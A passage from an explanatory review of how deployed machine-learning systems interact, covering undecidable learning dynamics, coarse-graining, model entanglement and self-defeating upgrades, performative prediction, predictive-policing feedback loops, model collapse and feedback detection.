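1. It starts from a set of polynomial equations, built by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, that describe motion on a 17-dimensional sphere. Each program and its input correspond to a starting point, and each possible output corresponds to a region. The path enters that region exactly when the program stops with that output.
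2. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations to the 18-dimensional space around the sphere, with an added term that pulls paths towards it. They then shift everything so that the coordinates stay positive, as probabilities must.
3. They treat each distinct product of variables in the equations as a variable of its own. This turns the equations into a standard model of competing populations, which is equivalent to the replicator dynamic of a game with one payoff matrix.
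4. The translation is exact, so the path of play from a given starting strategy enters a given region exactly when the original program stops with the matching output.

Players in this game follow a simple rule with guaranteed low regret. Even if an observer knows the payoffs and the starting strategy exactly, there is no general method for deciding whether play will ever reach a chosen region. Such a method would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

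Andrade and colleagues show that a game with "76 choose 18" plus one actions, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁷, is large enough for this, though they expect that fewer actions would do. The proof also encodes the program's input in an exact starting strategy, with no noise, whereas real systems round their numbers and receive stray inputs.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that deciding whether learning approaches an equilibrium is undecidable, because this is a special case of asking whether play reaches a region. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because special cases of an undecidable problem can be easy, as with the sequence 01010 in Rule 110. The conclusion would need a proof in which the regions that encode a program's output are close to equilibria.

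A more practical limitation is that the replicator dynamic changes continuously, while real algorithms update in steps. Multiplicative weights follows the replicator dynamic only approximately, and the bound on the gap between them grows exponentially with the number of updates. Given a number of steps k that is enough to tell whether a program stops, Andrade and colleagues can choose a step size small enough for multiplicative weights to simulate the program. Without such a limit, no step size is certain to be small enough. Their theorem for multiplicative weights therefore covers only bounded computations, whose outcomes anyone can decide by running them. They left the unbounded case open, and it appears to be still open in late 2026.

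### What stays predictable

A system's large-scale behaviour may be predictable even if nobody can predict the system in full. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 elementary automata by *coarse-graining*, or replacing a detailed description with a few summary variables. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a summary value and looked for a simpler rule that worked on the summaries alone. Summarising the starting row and then running the simpler rule had to give exactly the same result as running the full rule and then summarising.

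Rule 146 shows how this can work. Its rows look random, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting them. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and recorded only whether all three were 1. Those records follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and a stretch of 30 disappears after 15 steps of the original rule. The fine pattern around it is no easier to predict.

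A more familiar example is Rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which each car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld summarise each pair of cells by the number of cars in it. This gives three values, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. A rule using these values predicts how jams move without tracking individual cars.

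Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, but that figure overstates how predictable the automata are, because a coarse version counted even if it kept nearly all the detail and remained just as complex. For Rule 110, the one rule they considered proved irreducible, blocks of six cells have 64 possible states, and the coarse version kept 63. They also found versions of Rule 110 that could be predicted correctly, but the predictions were useless because these versions only recorded whether a block held a pattern that cannot occur after the first few steps, such as 01010. They found no coarse version for the other 16 rules, which include Rule 30.

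Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, concludes from this work that theorems about irreducibility are "useless for most practical purposes", because science usually predicts large-scale properties. We can apply the laws of heat, for example, without tracking molecules. This is a good reply to the claim that irreducibility makes all prediction impossible. But somebody still has to find a large-scale property that is both predictable and worth knowing. A regulator wants to know the average price, and that may not follow a simple rule.

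A useful summary of a game is the set of outcomes that play eventually cannot leave. A map of the game has a point for every combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player could switch actions without doing worse. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of one or more points that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. In the one-off pricing game of Hillenbrand and colleagues, two sellers each choose from nine prices, so the map has 81 points. Following arrows from any point can lead to the one where both sellers ask 2, and no arrow leads away from there, so it is the only sink.

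*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computer can find all the sinks in time roughly proportional to the size of the game's full payoff table. For a noisy version of the replicator dynamic, it also shows how to efficiently compute the probability of ending in each sink from a given starting combination of actions, in the limit as the noise disappears. Some sinks are cycles rather than single points. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a fast test of whether a particular cycle of play is stable. It proves that the answer is the same for the replicator dynamic and for players who always move towards their best response.

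These methods do not contradict the undecidability theorem, because they predict play in less detail. Their forecast is precise when a sink contains only one combination of prices, but almost useless when it contains most of the map, since play could move anywhere within it.

Size is another obstacle. Twenty sellers with nine prices each have 9²⁰ combinations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, so even an algorithm that checks each one only once would be too slow. Large games often have a compact description, for instance because each player's payoff depends on only a few others. But Hakim and colleagues note that finding sinks from such a description is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so computer scientists do not expect a fast general method.

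### What this means for deployed systems

These theorems rule out a prediction method that works for every possible learning system, including systems designed to defeat it. They do not show that any particular marketplace or group of AI agents is unpredictable. A company or regulator needs a method for only one system or a limited class of systems, and such a method may well exist.

Strict undecidability is also unlikely to be a problem in practice, because deployed software runs on machines with limited memory. The realistic worry is that a question has an answer that would take too long to find.

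Irreducibility limits how many steps a forecaster can skip, but a computer may still simulate the remaining steps faster than the real system takes them. The booksellers' programs changed their prices once a day, so even if their rules had been irreducible, anyone with copies of both programs could have simulated years of pricing in well under a second. Trading programs that already react as fast as their hardware allows are much harder to outpace. Agents built on language models fall in between. Each simulated step takes about as much computation as a real one, but a simulation can skip the time that real agents spend waiting for people, deliveries or other companies.

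Simulation still requires the rules and an accurate picture of the current state, so chaos is often a more serious limit than irreducibility. A forecaster who has to estimate rivals' strategies from their public behaviour gains little from a faster computer if small errors in those estimates grow exponentially.

Designers have some control over this. In the model of Sanders and colleagues, play settles at a single point if players forget quickly enough or react weakly enough to payoffs. But such players learn little from experience, and in the extreme case they choose almost at random.

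## Entanglement: how changing one model changes the others

*Entanglement* is a dependence between models in which changing one alters how the others perform. Companies often retrain or replace the models in their systems. The new version usually scores better on its own tests, but the whole system may not improve, because the change also affects the other models. A simulation of the system also stays accurate only while its components stay the same.

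*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described the problem from experience at Google. *Technical debt* is a programmers' metaphor for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper argued that machine learning adds new kinds of debt, and summed up entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applied this to a model's inputs, its settings and the selection of its training data.

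A model with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose a bookseller forecasts demand from two signals, each equal to true demand plus an independent error. All quantities are measured as differences from their averages, and demand and both errors have a variance of 1. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error gives each signal a weight of 1/3. If someone improves the first signal so that its error variance drops to 1/4, the best weights become 2/3 and 1/6. The second signal's weight halves even though the signal has not changed. The mean squared error falls from 1/3 to 1/4 with the old weights, and to 1/6 after retraining.

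Better data can do harm if nobody retrains the model. Sculley and colleagues warn of this risk when an input was previously miscalibrated. If a signal has always been twice the true value, the model has learned to halve it, and an unannounced correction makes the model's estimate half what it should be.

But "everything" is an exaggeration. If the two signals had been uncorrelated, changing one would not have moved the other's weight in a linear model. Sculley and colleagues also gave no measurements of how common entanglement is. In their review of 60 studies, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues class the 2015 paper as a conceptual essay.

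### Undeclared consumers and correction cascades

An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, one team saves its predictions to a log, which another team's program starts reading. The owners cannot test how an update affects a program they don't know about. The second program may also create a hidden feedback loop, in which systems influence each other through the world. Compilers can trace dependencies in code automatically, but Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data. They therefore recommended restricting who can read a model's output.

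A *correction cascade* begins when a team has a model for one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and as a quick solution trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Suppose a model underestimates delivery times in cities by ten minutes, and a second model learns to add ten. If the first model's owners fix the underestimate, the system will overestimate city delivery times by ten minutes until somebody retrains the second model. Other teams may have added further corrections on top. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single model more accurate makes the system worse. They suggest teaching the original model to handle the special cases, or building a separate model.

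### Improvements that do harm even after retraining

Retraining would solve the delivery-time problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether improving one model can make a system worse even after all the downstream models have been retrained.

They represent a system as a directed acyclic graph. Each point is a model, each arrow carries one model's output to another as input, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Models that a path of arrows leads to are *downstream* of the model where it begins. Suppose a team replaces model v with v′ and then retrains each downstream model w by the same method, giving w′. The change is a *self-defeating improvement* if

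loss(v′) ≤ loss(v), but loss(w′) > loss(w) for at least one downstream model w.

Each model has its own fixed test and its own measure of loss. Wu and colleagues assume that teams train their models separately, because an upstream model may belong to a cloud provider or have thousands of downstream users.

To see how this can happen, they split the downstream model's risk, meaning its expected loss above the lowest that any system could achieve. Let R be the trained model's expected loss and R* the lowest possible. R† is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve with the current upstream model, and R_H is the lowest within the family of models that the downstream team is using. Then

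R − R* = (R† − R*) + (R_H − R†) + (R − R_H).

The first term is the *upstream error*, which comes from what the upstream model fails to pass on. An upstream model trained to tell cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs in the same way, but a downstream model could then no longer use its output to identify breeds. The second term, the *approximation error*, comes from using a limited family of models. In one illustration, the upstream model's predictions move closer to the truth, but a straight line no longer separates the two classes, and the downstream model is limited to straight lines. The third term, the *estimation error*, comes from imperfect training on limited data. Better inputs may require a more complicated boundary, which a model trained on six examples is unlikely to find.

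At least one of these terms must rise in a self-defeating improvement. The upstream error cannot rise if the old output can be worked out from the new one, because an ideal downstream model could reconstruct the old output. The other two terms can rise even then.

### Two models whose errors cancel

Another problem arises when a downstream model combines the outputs of two upstream models. Suppose models u and v each predict whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and model w receives only their two outputs. The table gives the outputs of u, v and an improved model, u′, for 100 photographs.

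| Photographs | Number | u | v | u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty, group A | 20 | yes | no | no |
| Empty, group B | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| Empty, group C | 10 | no | yes | no |
| Empty, group D | 10 | no | no | no |

Models u and v each misclassify 20 photographs, but never the same ones. If w answers "yes" only when both of them do, it is right every time. Replacing u with u′ raises the upstream model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent but lowers the system's from 100 to 90 percent. Retraining w cannot help, because the ten photographs in group B now produce the same pair of answers as the photographs of real pedestrians.

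Wu and colleagues call the added loss *upstream compatibility error*, meaning the loss that occurs because v is not the best match for the current version of u. If the ten remaining mistakes of u′ had been in group A instead, the system would have stayed perfect. Both versions of u′ would score 90 percent, so an engineer who tested u′ alone could not tell which was safe to install.

### Detecting cars and pedestrians

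Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic vision system for driving that uses two cameras side by side. An object's *disparity* is how far it shifts between the two images. Its depth is a constant divided by its disparity, so a small error in disparity causes a much larger error in depth for distant objects. One model estimates disparity, a fixed program converts the estimates into points in space, and separate models detect cars and pedestrians.

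The researchers trained one disparity model to minimise depth errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second had the lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28, so it counted as the improvement. They then trained two types of detector on each model's output. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better. The pedestrian test covers only people within 20 metres.

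| Detector and task | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

All four scores fell on a second measure, which is based on a view of the scene from above. Using the true disparities raised every score by at least 15 points on both measures, so better depth information clearly can help, and the harm came from an improvement that was small and uneven.

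The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres, where its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but less accurate farther away, where most of the cars were. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the car result to upstream error. This is doubtful on their own definition, because an ideal detector could work out depth directly from the camera images, which they say the detectors also receive. The drop was also only about one point, and the results have no error bars.

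The pedestrian result is more surprising because the disparity model had improved at the distances the test covered. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians was disrupting the detectors' training. When they removed those pedestrians from the training data, the improved disparity model gave better results than the original for both detectors. But Point-RCNN then scored 34.20, no better than the 34.42 it had scored with the original disparity model and the full training data. Only Frustum PointNet improved on its original score, reaching 46.14.

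### Software modules and learned models

Ordinary software avoids much of this trouble by using *modules*, interchangeable parts with a specification. A sorting routine must return the same items in order, and a programmer can replace it with any faster routine that does so. Developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write such a specification. "Estimate depth accurately" does not work as one, because no model meets it exactly and the detectors depend on the particular errors a model makes.

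Developers instruct language models through prompts. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a behavioural specification, but notes that a new model may interpret it differently. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), Xu and Wu measured changes between versions by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, yet on 6 percent of the questions the success rate reliably fell by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when the marking ignored small differences in format. A human reader might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that reads the output. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent, so changes may be rarer in everyday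 use.

Learned models can behave more like modules if their outputs have a narrow, fixed form. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this by having one model write an agent's memory and another read it, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 48 invented histories. With free-form notes, Qwen answered 47.2 percent of questions correctly from its own and 33.9 percent from Llama's. Llama answered 37.6 percent correctly from its own and 47.5 percent from Qwen's. When the writer instead filled in a fixed set of fields, swapping the writer changed accuracy by no more than 0.11 points.

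Both models did better with Qwen's free-form notes, and reading its own notes gave a model an advantage of only 1.7 points, averaged over the two directions. Most of the difference that looks like strong entanglement therefore came from Qwen writing better notes. The fixed fields also suited the test unusually well, because Goyal and Ray had based them on the structure of the invented histories.

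Other remedies have limits too. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input until engineers have checked the new version, but the copy may become outdated. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating outputs, so that events given a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. That would protect a downstream model from a sudden change of scale, but not from a new version that makes mistakes on different photographs than the old one did.

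A team can also test the whole system after each change. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), based on a year of running systems with several models, reports that swapping one model and comparing the results isolated that model's effect well, whereas measuring each model separately had failed to reveal system-wide problems. Entanglement therefore makes the effect of an upgrade hard to predict from the new model's own scores, but not necessarily hard to measure. These tests still miss effects on undeclared consumers, because nobody knows to include them.

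### Technical debt in agentic systems

In 2026, several groups extended these ideas to AI agents. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) defines *agentic technical debt* as debt that arises and spreads through agents' autonomy, interaction and adaptation. It gives each of 31 known kinds of debt an equivalent for agents. Undeclared consumers, for example, become agents that rely on one another's outputs or stored memories without any record of the dependency. These equivalents are plausible, but they rest on a reinterpretation of 60 earlier studies and on agreement among the researchers, who did not measure any agents. Only six of those studies mention undeclared consumers, and only four mention entanglement.

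Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, offer a formula. A team scores six sources of debt from 0 to 1, including prompts, tools, memory and dependence on a particular provider, and combines them as

D = Σᵢ ωᵢdᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ωᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ,

with the result limited to the range 0 to 1. Here dᵢ is the score for source i, and the ω terms are weights. The second sum represents entanglement, since it makes a fragile prompt count for more when the tools are also unreliable. Hydari and colleagues illustrate the formula with a simulated accounts department, and say that a team with little data can set the second set of weights to zero. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) fits an equation of the same form to agents' performance across all 32 combinations of five optional components. Experiments of this kind could replace guesses about which parts interact.

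Studies of real code provide firmer evidence, though mostly about how software depends on models rather than how agents affect one another. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched 477 code repositories for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. Such comments made up 3.95 percent of the total in projects using language models and 4.10 percent in older machine-learning projects, so the newer projects were no worse by this measure. Dependence on a particular model accounted for 11.2 percent of the shortcuts in a hand-classified sample of only 143 comments. The method will also miss undeclared consumers, because programmers cannot admit to a dependency they don't know about.

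*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) examined add-ons that combine scripts with written instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. When developers changed a script and an instruction file together within the same skill, the changes were functionally linked 78 percent of the time. For example, changing how a script is used may require new instructions for the agent.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) gives a rough measure of the work such dependence creates, based on public code changes that moved applications off models that providers have retired. Developers made most of these changes after the shutdown date. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 added lines, those with tools or agents needed 63, and those built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the fine-tuning no longer applied to the replacement. The fine-tuned group had only 62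 applications, and larger applications may need more changes for other reasons. Because the old models were gone or about to go, the figures measure the work of replacing a model, not whether a better model makes the system worse.

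## Feedback loops that run through the world

In the vision system of Wu and colleagues, the disparity model affected the detectors but was not affected by them. Many deployed models also affect the world that supplies their next batch of training data.

Sculley and colleagues define a *direct feedback loop* as one in which a model affects the selection of its own future training data. This can happen whenever a team trains an ordinary supervised model on the results of the model's own choices, a practice they describe as common. For instance, a recommendation system gets no clicks on items it never shows. In theory the team should use a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options it rates poorly, but such algorithms may not cope with the number of options in a real product.

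In a *hidden feedback loop*, systems influence each other only through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page on which one system picks products and another picks reviews. If better reviews draw clicks away from the products, the product system learns from the change and picks differently, which then affects clicks on the reviews. The stock-market models of two investment companies can also form a loop, because a bug in one may move the prices that the other learns from.

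Such a loop would not be visible in either system's code or logs. The product system's code uses clicks on products and contains no reference to reviews. Its log may show that clicks on lamps fell on a Tuesday, but not that new reviews appeared beside the lamps that day. The two systems are connected through the visitor's attention, which neither log records. A company that owned both systems could compare their logs, but each investment company sees only prices, which move for many other reasons. An undeclared consumer is easier to find because it has to read the model's output somewhere, and access records could reveal it.

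### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provided a general theory of direct loops. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because a model predicts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution, D(θ), and each retraining fits a new model to data that the previous one helped to create:

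θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may still converge, but in some cases it never does.

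When the model is a single number and the loss is the squared error, β equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Suppose 6 percent of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by ε points because the bank charges more interest. The bank starts by predicting 6 percent, then each time predicts the rate it last observed.

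| Retraining | Predicted default rate, ε = 0.4 | Predicted default rate, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 59.6% |

With ε = 0.4, the gap to the stable point of 10 percent shrinks by 60 percent with each retraining. With ε = 1.2, each increase in the prediction is 1.2 times the last, and the prediction reaches 99 percent at the seventh retraining. It then stops at 100 percent, the highest possible rate. At that point the model is stable and perfectly accurate, because the bank predicts that every borrower will default and they all do. A real bank would have stopped lending long before then.

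A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss after accounting for each model's effect on the data, but it need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With one choice of parameters, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of an event that then happens 75 percent of the time. Predicting 83 percent gives a lower average squared error, because the higher forecast raises the true probability to 77 percent and makes the event easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining settles on the model with the highest possible loss.

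### Several predictors at once

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to several learners that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the price they are forecasting. The outcome is

y = (θ⁰ − Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) · x + noise,

where x is a list of features, θ⁰ is their effect without any predictors, and θᵢ is the list of weights that predictor i gives them. Each predictor's weights are never negative and sum to 1. The number λᵢ is the predictor's influence, such as a fund's capital, and L is the total influence of all the predictors. After each round, every predictor updates its weights with a version of the multiplicative weights algorithm that uses the factor exp(−ηg), where g is the slope of its loss for that weight and η is the learning rate.

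Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed set of influences and under some technical conditions, the predictors converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. In this model the stable point is also optimal. But they also prove that with two features and any fixed learning rate shared by all the predictors, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. Here "chaotic" means Li–Yorke chaos, in which there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

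If all the predictors start with the same weights, one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole system. In Piliouras and Yu's numerical example it follows

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(20η(1 + L)(pₜ − 0.7))),

with a stable point at 0.7. The table applies this formula with L = 14, which could mean one very influential predictor or fourteen with an influence of 1 each.

| Round | η = 0.02 | η = 0.04 | η = 0.05 |
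|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.834 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.756 | 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.702 | 0.613 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0.699 | 0.819 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.521 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.903 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.449 | 0.340 |

The first column settles, and the second eventually alternates between about 0.46 and 0.94. The third uses the setting that Piliouras and Yu found to be chaotic.

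The stable point attracts nearby paths only while η(1 + L) is below about 0.476. At η = 0.02, the predictors would stop settling once their total influence, L, passed about 23, even if none of them changed its method. A fund that knows only its own learning rate cannot tell how close the market is to that limit.

A cautious learner moves only part of the way towards each newly fitted model, or trains on a long history instead of the latest data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that penalises large jumps between one model and the next. If each retraining still moves the full distance, retraining less often slows the swings but does not make them smaller.

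Caution works in Piliouras and Yu's model because the minus sign in the equation for y makes predictions partly self-defeating. A traffic app that predicts a long delay may have the same effect by sending drivers elsewhere. If the actual delay is 44 − 1.2θ minutes when the app predicts θ, a prediction of 20 is stable. But if the app starts at 21 and retrains fully each time, its prediction drops to 18.8, rises to 21.4, and keeps swinging wider. Moving only halfway each time cuts the error by 90 percent per step. Smaller steps can stop a loop from overshooting in this way, but they only slow a loop that reinforces itself. For the bank with ε = 1.2, moving halfway makes each increase 10 percent larger than the last, instead of 20 percent.

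Whether retraining converges also depends on which learners influence which. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) puts these influences in a matrix, where each entry limits how far one learner's model can shift another's best response. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor, is below 1. For two learners that affect only each other, the product of the two entries must be below 1, a condition the booksellers' multipliers failed to meet. A strong influence of one learner on the other therefore doesn't prevent convergence if there is no influence in the other direction.

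This test is hard to apply because each entry describes how one learner would have responded if another had deployed a different model. Mahrous and Di Pietro also suggest penalising distance from a fixed reference model, which can stabilise even a self-reinforcing loop. If the bank with ε = 1.2 gives half as much weight to staying near its original 6 percent as to matching the data, its prediction settles at 30 percent. The actual default rate would then be 42 percent, so the prediction would be stable but permanently 12 percentage points too low.

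*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) offers a more reassuring result. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm and losses are bounded, the mixture of all the models deployed so far approaches stability, however strongly people respond. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. With retraining on the latest data, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but with retraining on the full history, it approaches ½. However, the theorem applies to a random draw from past models, and the latest model may keep changing, so the result is little help to an outsider trying to forecast next week's model.

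### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software to decide where to patrol, based on records of past crime. Officers find crimes only where they patrol, so the software can shape its own data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two regions. Every day, someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching region, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in.

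Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to region A and 11 percent of visits to region B. If patrols start evenly split, B will receive 52.4 percent of new balls, which raises its share of patrols. When that share reaches 60 percent, B receives 62.3 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100 percent, although a fair allocation would give it 52.4 percent.

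The proof concerns the infinite long run, and in this example the drift is extremely slow. On average, B's count grows as A's count raised to the power 1.1. From an even start, A's count would have to grow about a thousandfold before B had two thirds of the patrols. The drift is faster when the gap is wider or the memory is shorter. Simulations used estimated drug use in two regions of Oakland and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing after each round. The busier region, whose fair share was 56.7 percent, ended up with all the patrols within 1,000 days.

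The proposed correction discards crime records from each region in proportion to its share of patrols. If a region receives 90 percent of visits, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes that officers find there and 10 percent of those found in the other region. When region A's share of visits is p, new A balls are added to the urn at a rate of p × λ_A × (1 − p) and new B balls at (1 − p) × λ_B × p, where λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit. Both rates contain the factor p(1 − p), so the balls are added in proportion to the true crime rates. The corrected urn settled near the right allocation. The same filter worked on average in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, though the predictions stayed noisy.

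Residents' crime reports do not depend on where police patrol, so including them weakens the loop considerably. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the urn formula gives the busier Oakland region about 60 percent of patrols, a bias of three percentage points rather than a runaway. However, Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds of record reflect true crime rates, and they warn that their correction may fail otherwise. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, which could make the loop correct itself if patrols prevented enough crime.

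This evidence comes from simulations, not from measurements of a city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also relies on simulation. In its simulated Baltimore, police were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. Uneven patrols are not necessarily a mistake, since crime is unevenly spread too.

### Models trained on other models' output

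Language models learn partly from web pages, and other language models now write some of those pages. If two companies' models learn from each other's published text, they form a hidden loop. The main worry is *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines this as a decline in performance as successive models train on more and more AI-generated data, and concludes that it is inevitable when developers use no real data.

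Suppose a phrase appears in 1 percent of human texts, and each new model trains on only 100 texts written by the previous model. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase, and a model that copies the frequencies it sees will then never produce it again. Other rare phrases disappear in the same way, while common ones survive. This may be why, according to *SynthSentry* (2026), language models stay fluent but get more facts wrong in experiments where each trains on the previous one's output.

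Researchers seem to disagree about how much real data prevents this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 percent makes a difference, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed shares are not enough. Both can be right. If one of the 100 texts is always human, the phrase can return, but the human text contains it only about once in a hundred generations, so most models in the sequence will lack it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model improving as its training set grows, which is different from models getting worse with each generation.

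*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a proof that errors can stay bounded if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schaffelder and Gatt, which found that models were more fragile when their synthetic data came from only a few sources.

Quality therefore degrades in a closed loop, but developers rarely run one. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that language models have improved significantly by learning from their own output. Developers can select that output, for instance by keeping only programs that pass a test, which adds information that the model did not supply. Selection is only as reliable as the test, and facts are harder to test than code. It is much less clear how much unlabelled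 machine-written text has already harmed released models.

### Benign loops and how to detect them

A feedback loop is benign if its effect shrinks with each cycle and it settles in an acceptable state. Sometimes a system makes predictions so that people can change the outcome. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes systems that identify police officers at risk of misconduct or other harmful incidents so that supervisors can step in. If the supervisors succeed, many of the predictions will turn out wrong. Retraining on the new records can then cause trouble, because these officers may look as if they were never at risk. The paper describes a similar loop in a clinical system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care, since its outreach becomes part of the histories used to train the next model.

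A system's predictions today and tomorrow usually resemble each other even without a feedback loop, so a correlation between them is little evidence of one. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) solves this by adding a small random number to each published prediction, then measuring how strongly the next round of predictions depends on those numbers. Because the numbers are random, any dependence must come from feedback. The method works even if nobody knows the path the feedback takes, and *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that it can expose "rogue" uses of a prediction.

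The result is a slope, which plays the same role as ε in the bank example. If raising a prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.4, the slope is 0.4 and the effect fades. If the slope is above 1, the effect grows. The standard error is s/(σ√n), where s is the natural spread of the predictions, σ is the spread of the added noise and n is the number of predictions. With noise a tenth as large as the natural spread, 10,000 predictions give a standard error of 0.1, and a million give 0.01. Adding more noise makes the measurement more precise but the published predictions less accurate.

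A search engine can easily collect a million predictions, but a bank with a few thousand borrowers would have to add much more noise and would therefore charge some of them the wrong interest rate. The test also compares only one round with the next, so it can miss feedback that takes months to return. Each item also gets different noise, so the noise largely cancels out in any loop that runs through an average, such as the overall level of a market.

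## Co-adaptation: pricing algorithms that learn from each other

Few of a bank's borrowers run software that learns from the bank's behaviour, whereas competing sellers may well run software that learns from their rivals' behaviour. *Co-adaptation* is learning by several systems at once, each adjusting to the others' changing behaviour. A learning algorithm estimates what an action will earn from what it earned before, but if a rival is also learning, the rival's behaviour may have changed since then, and the same action may now earn a different amount.

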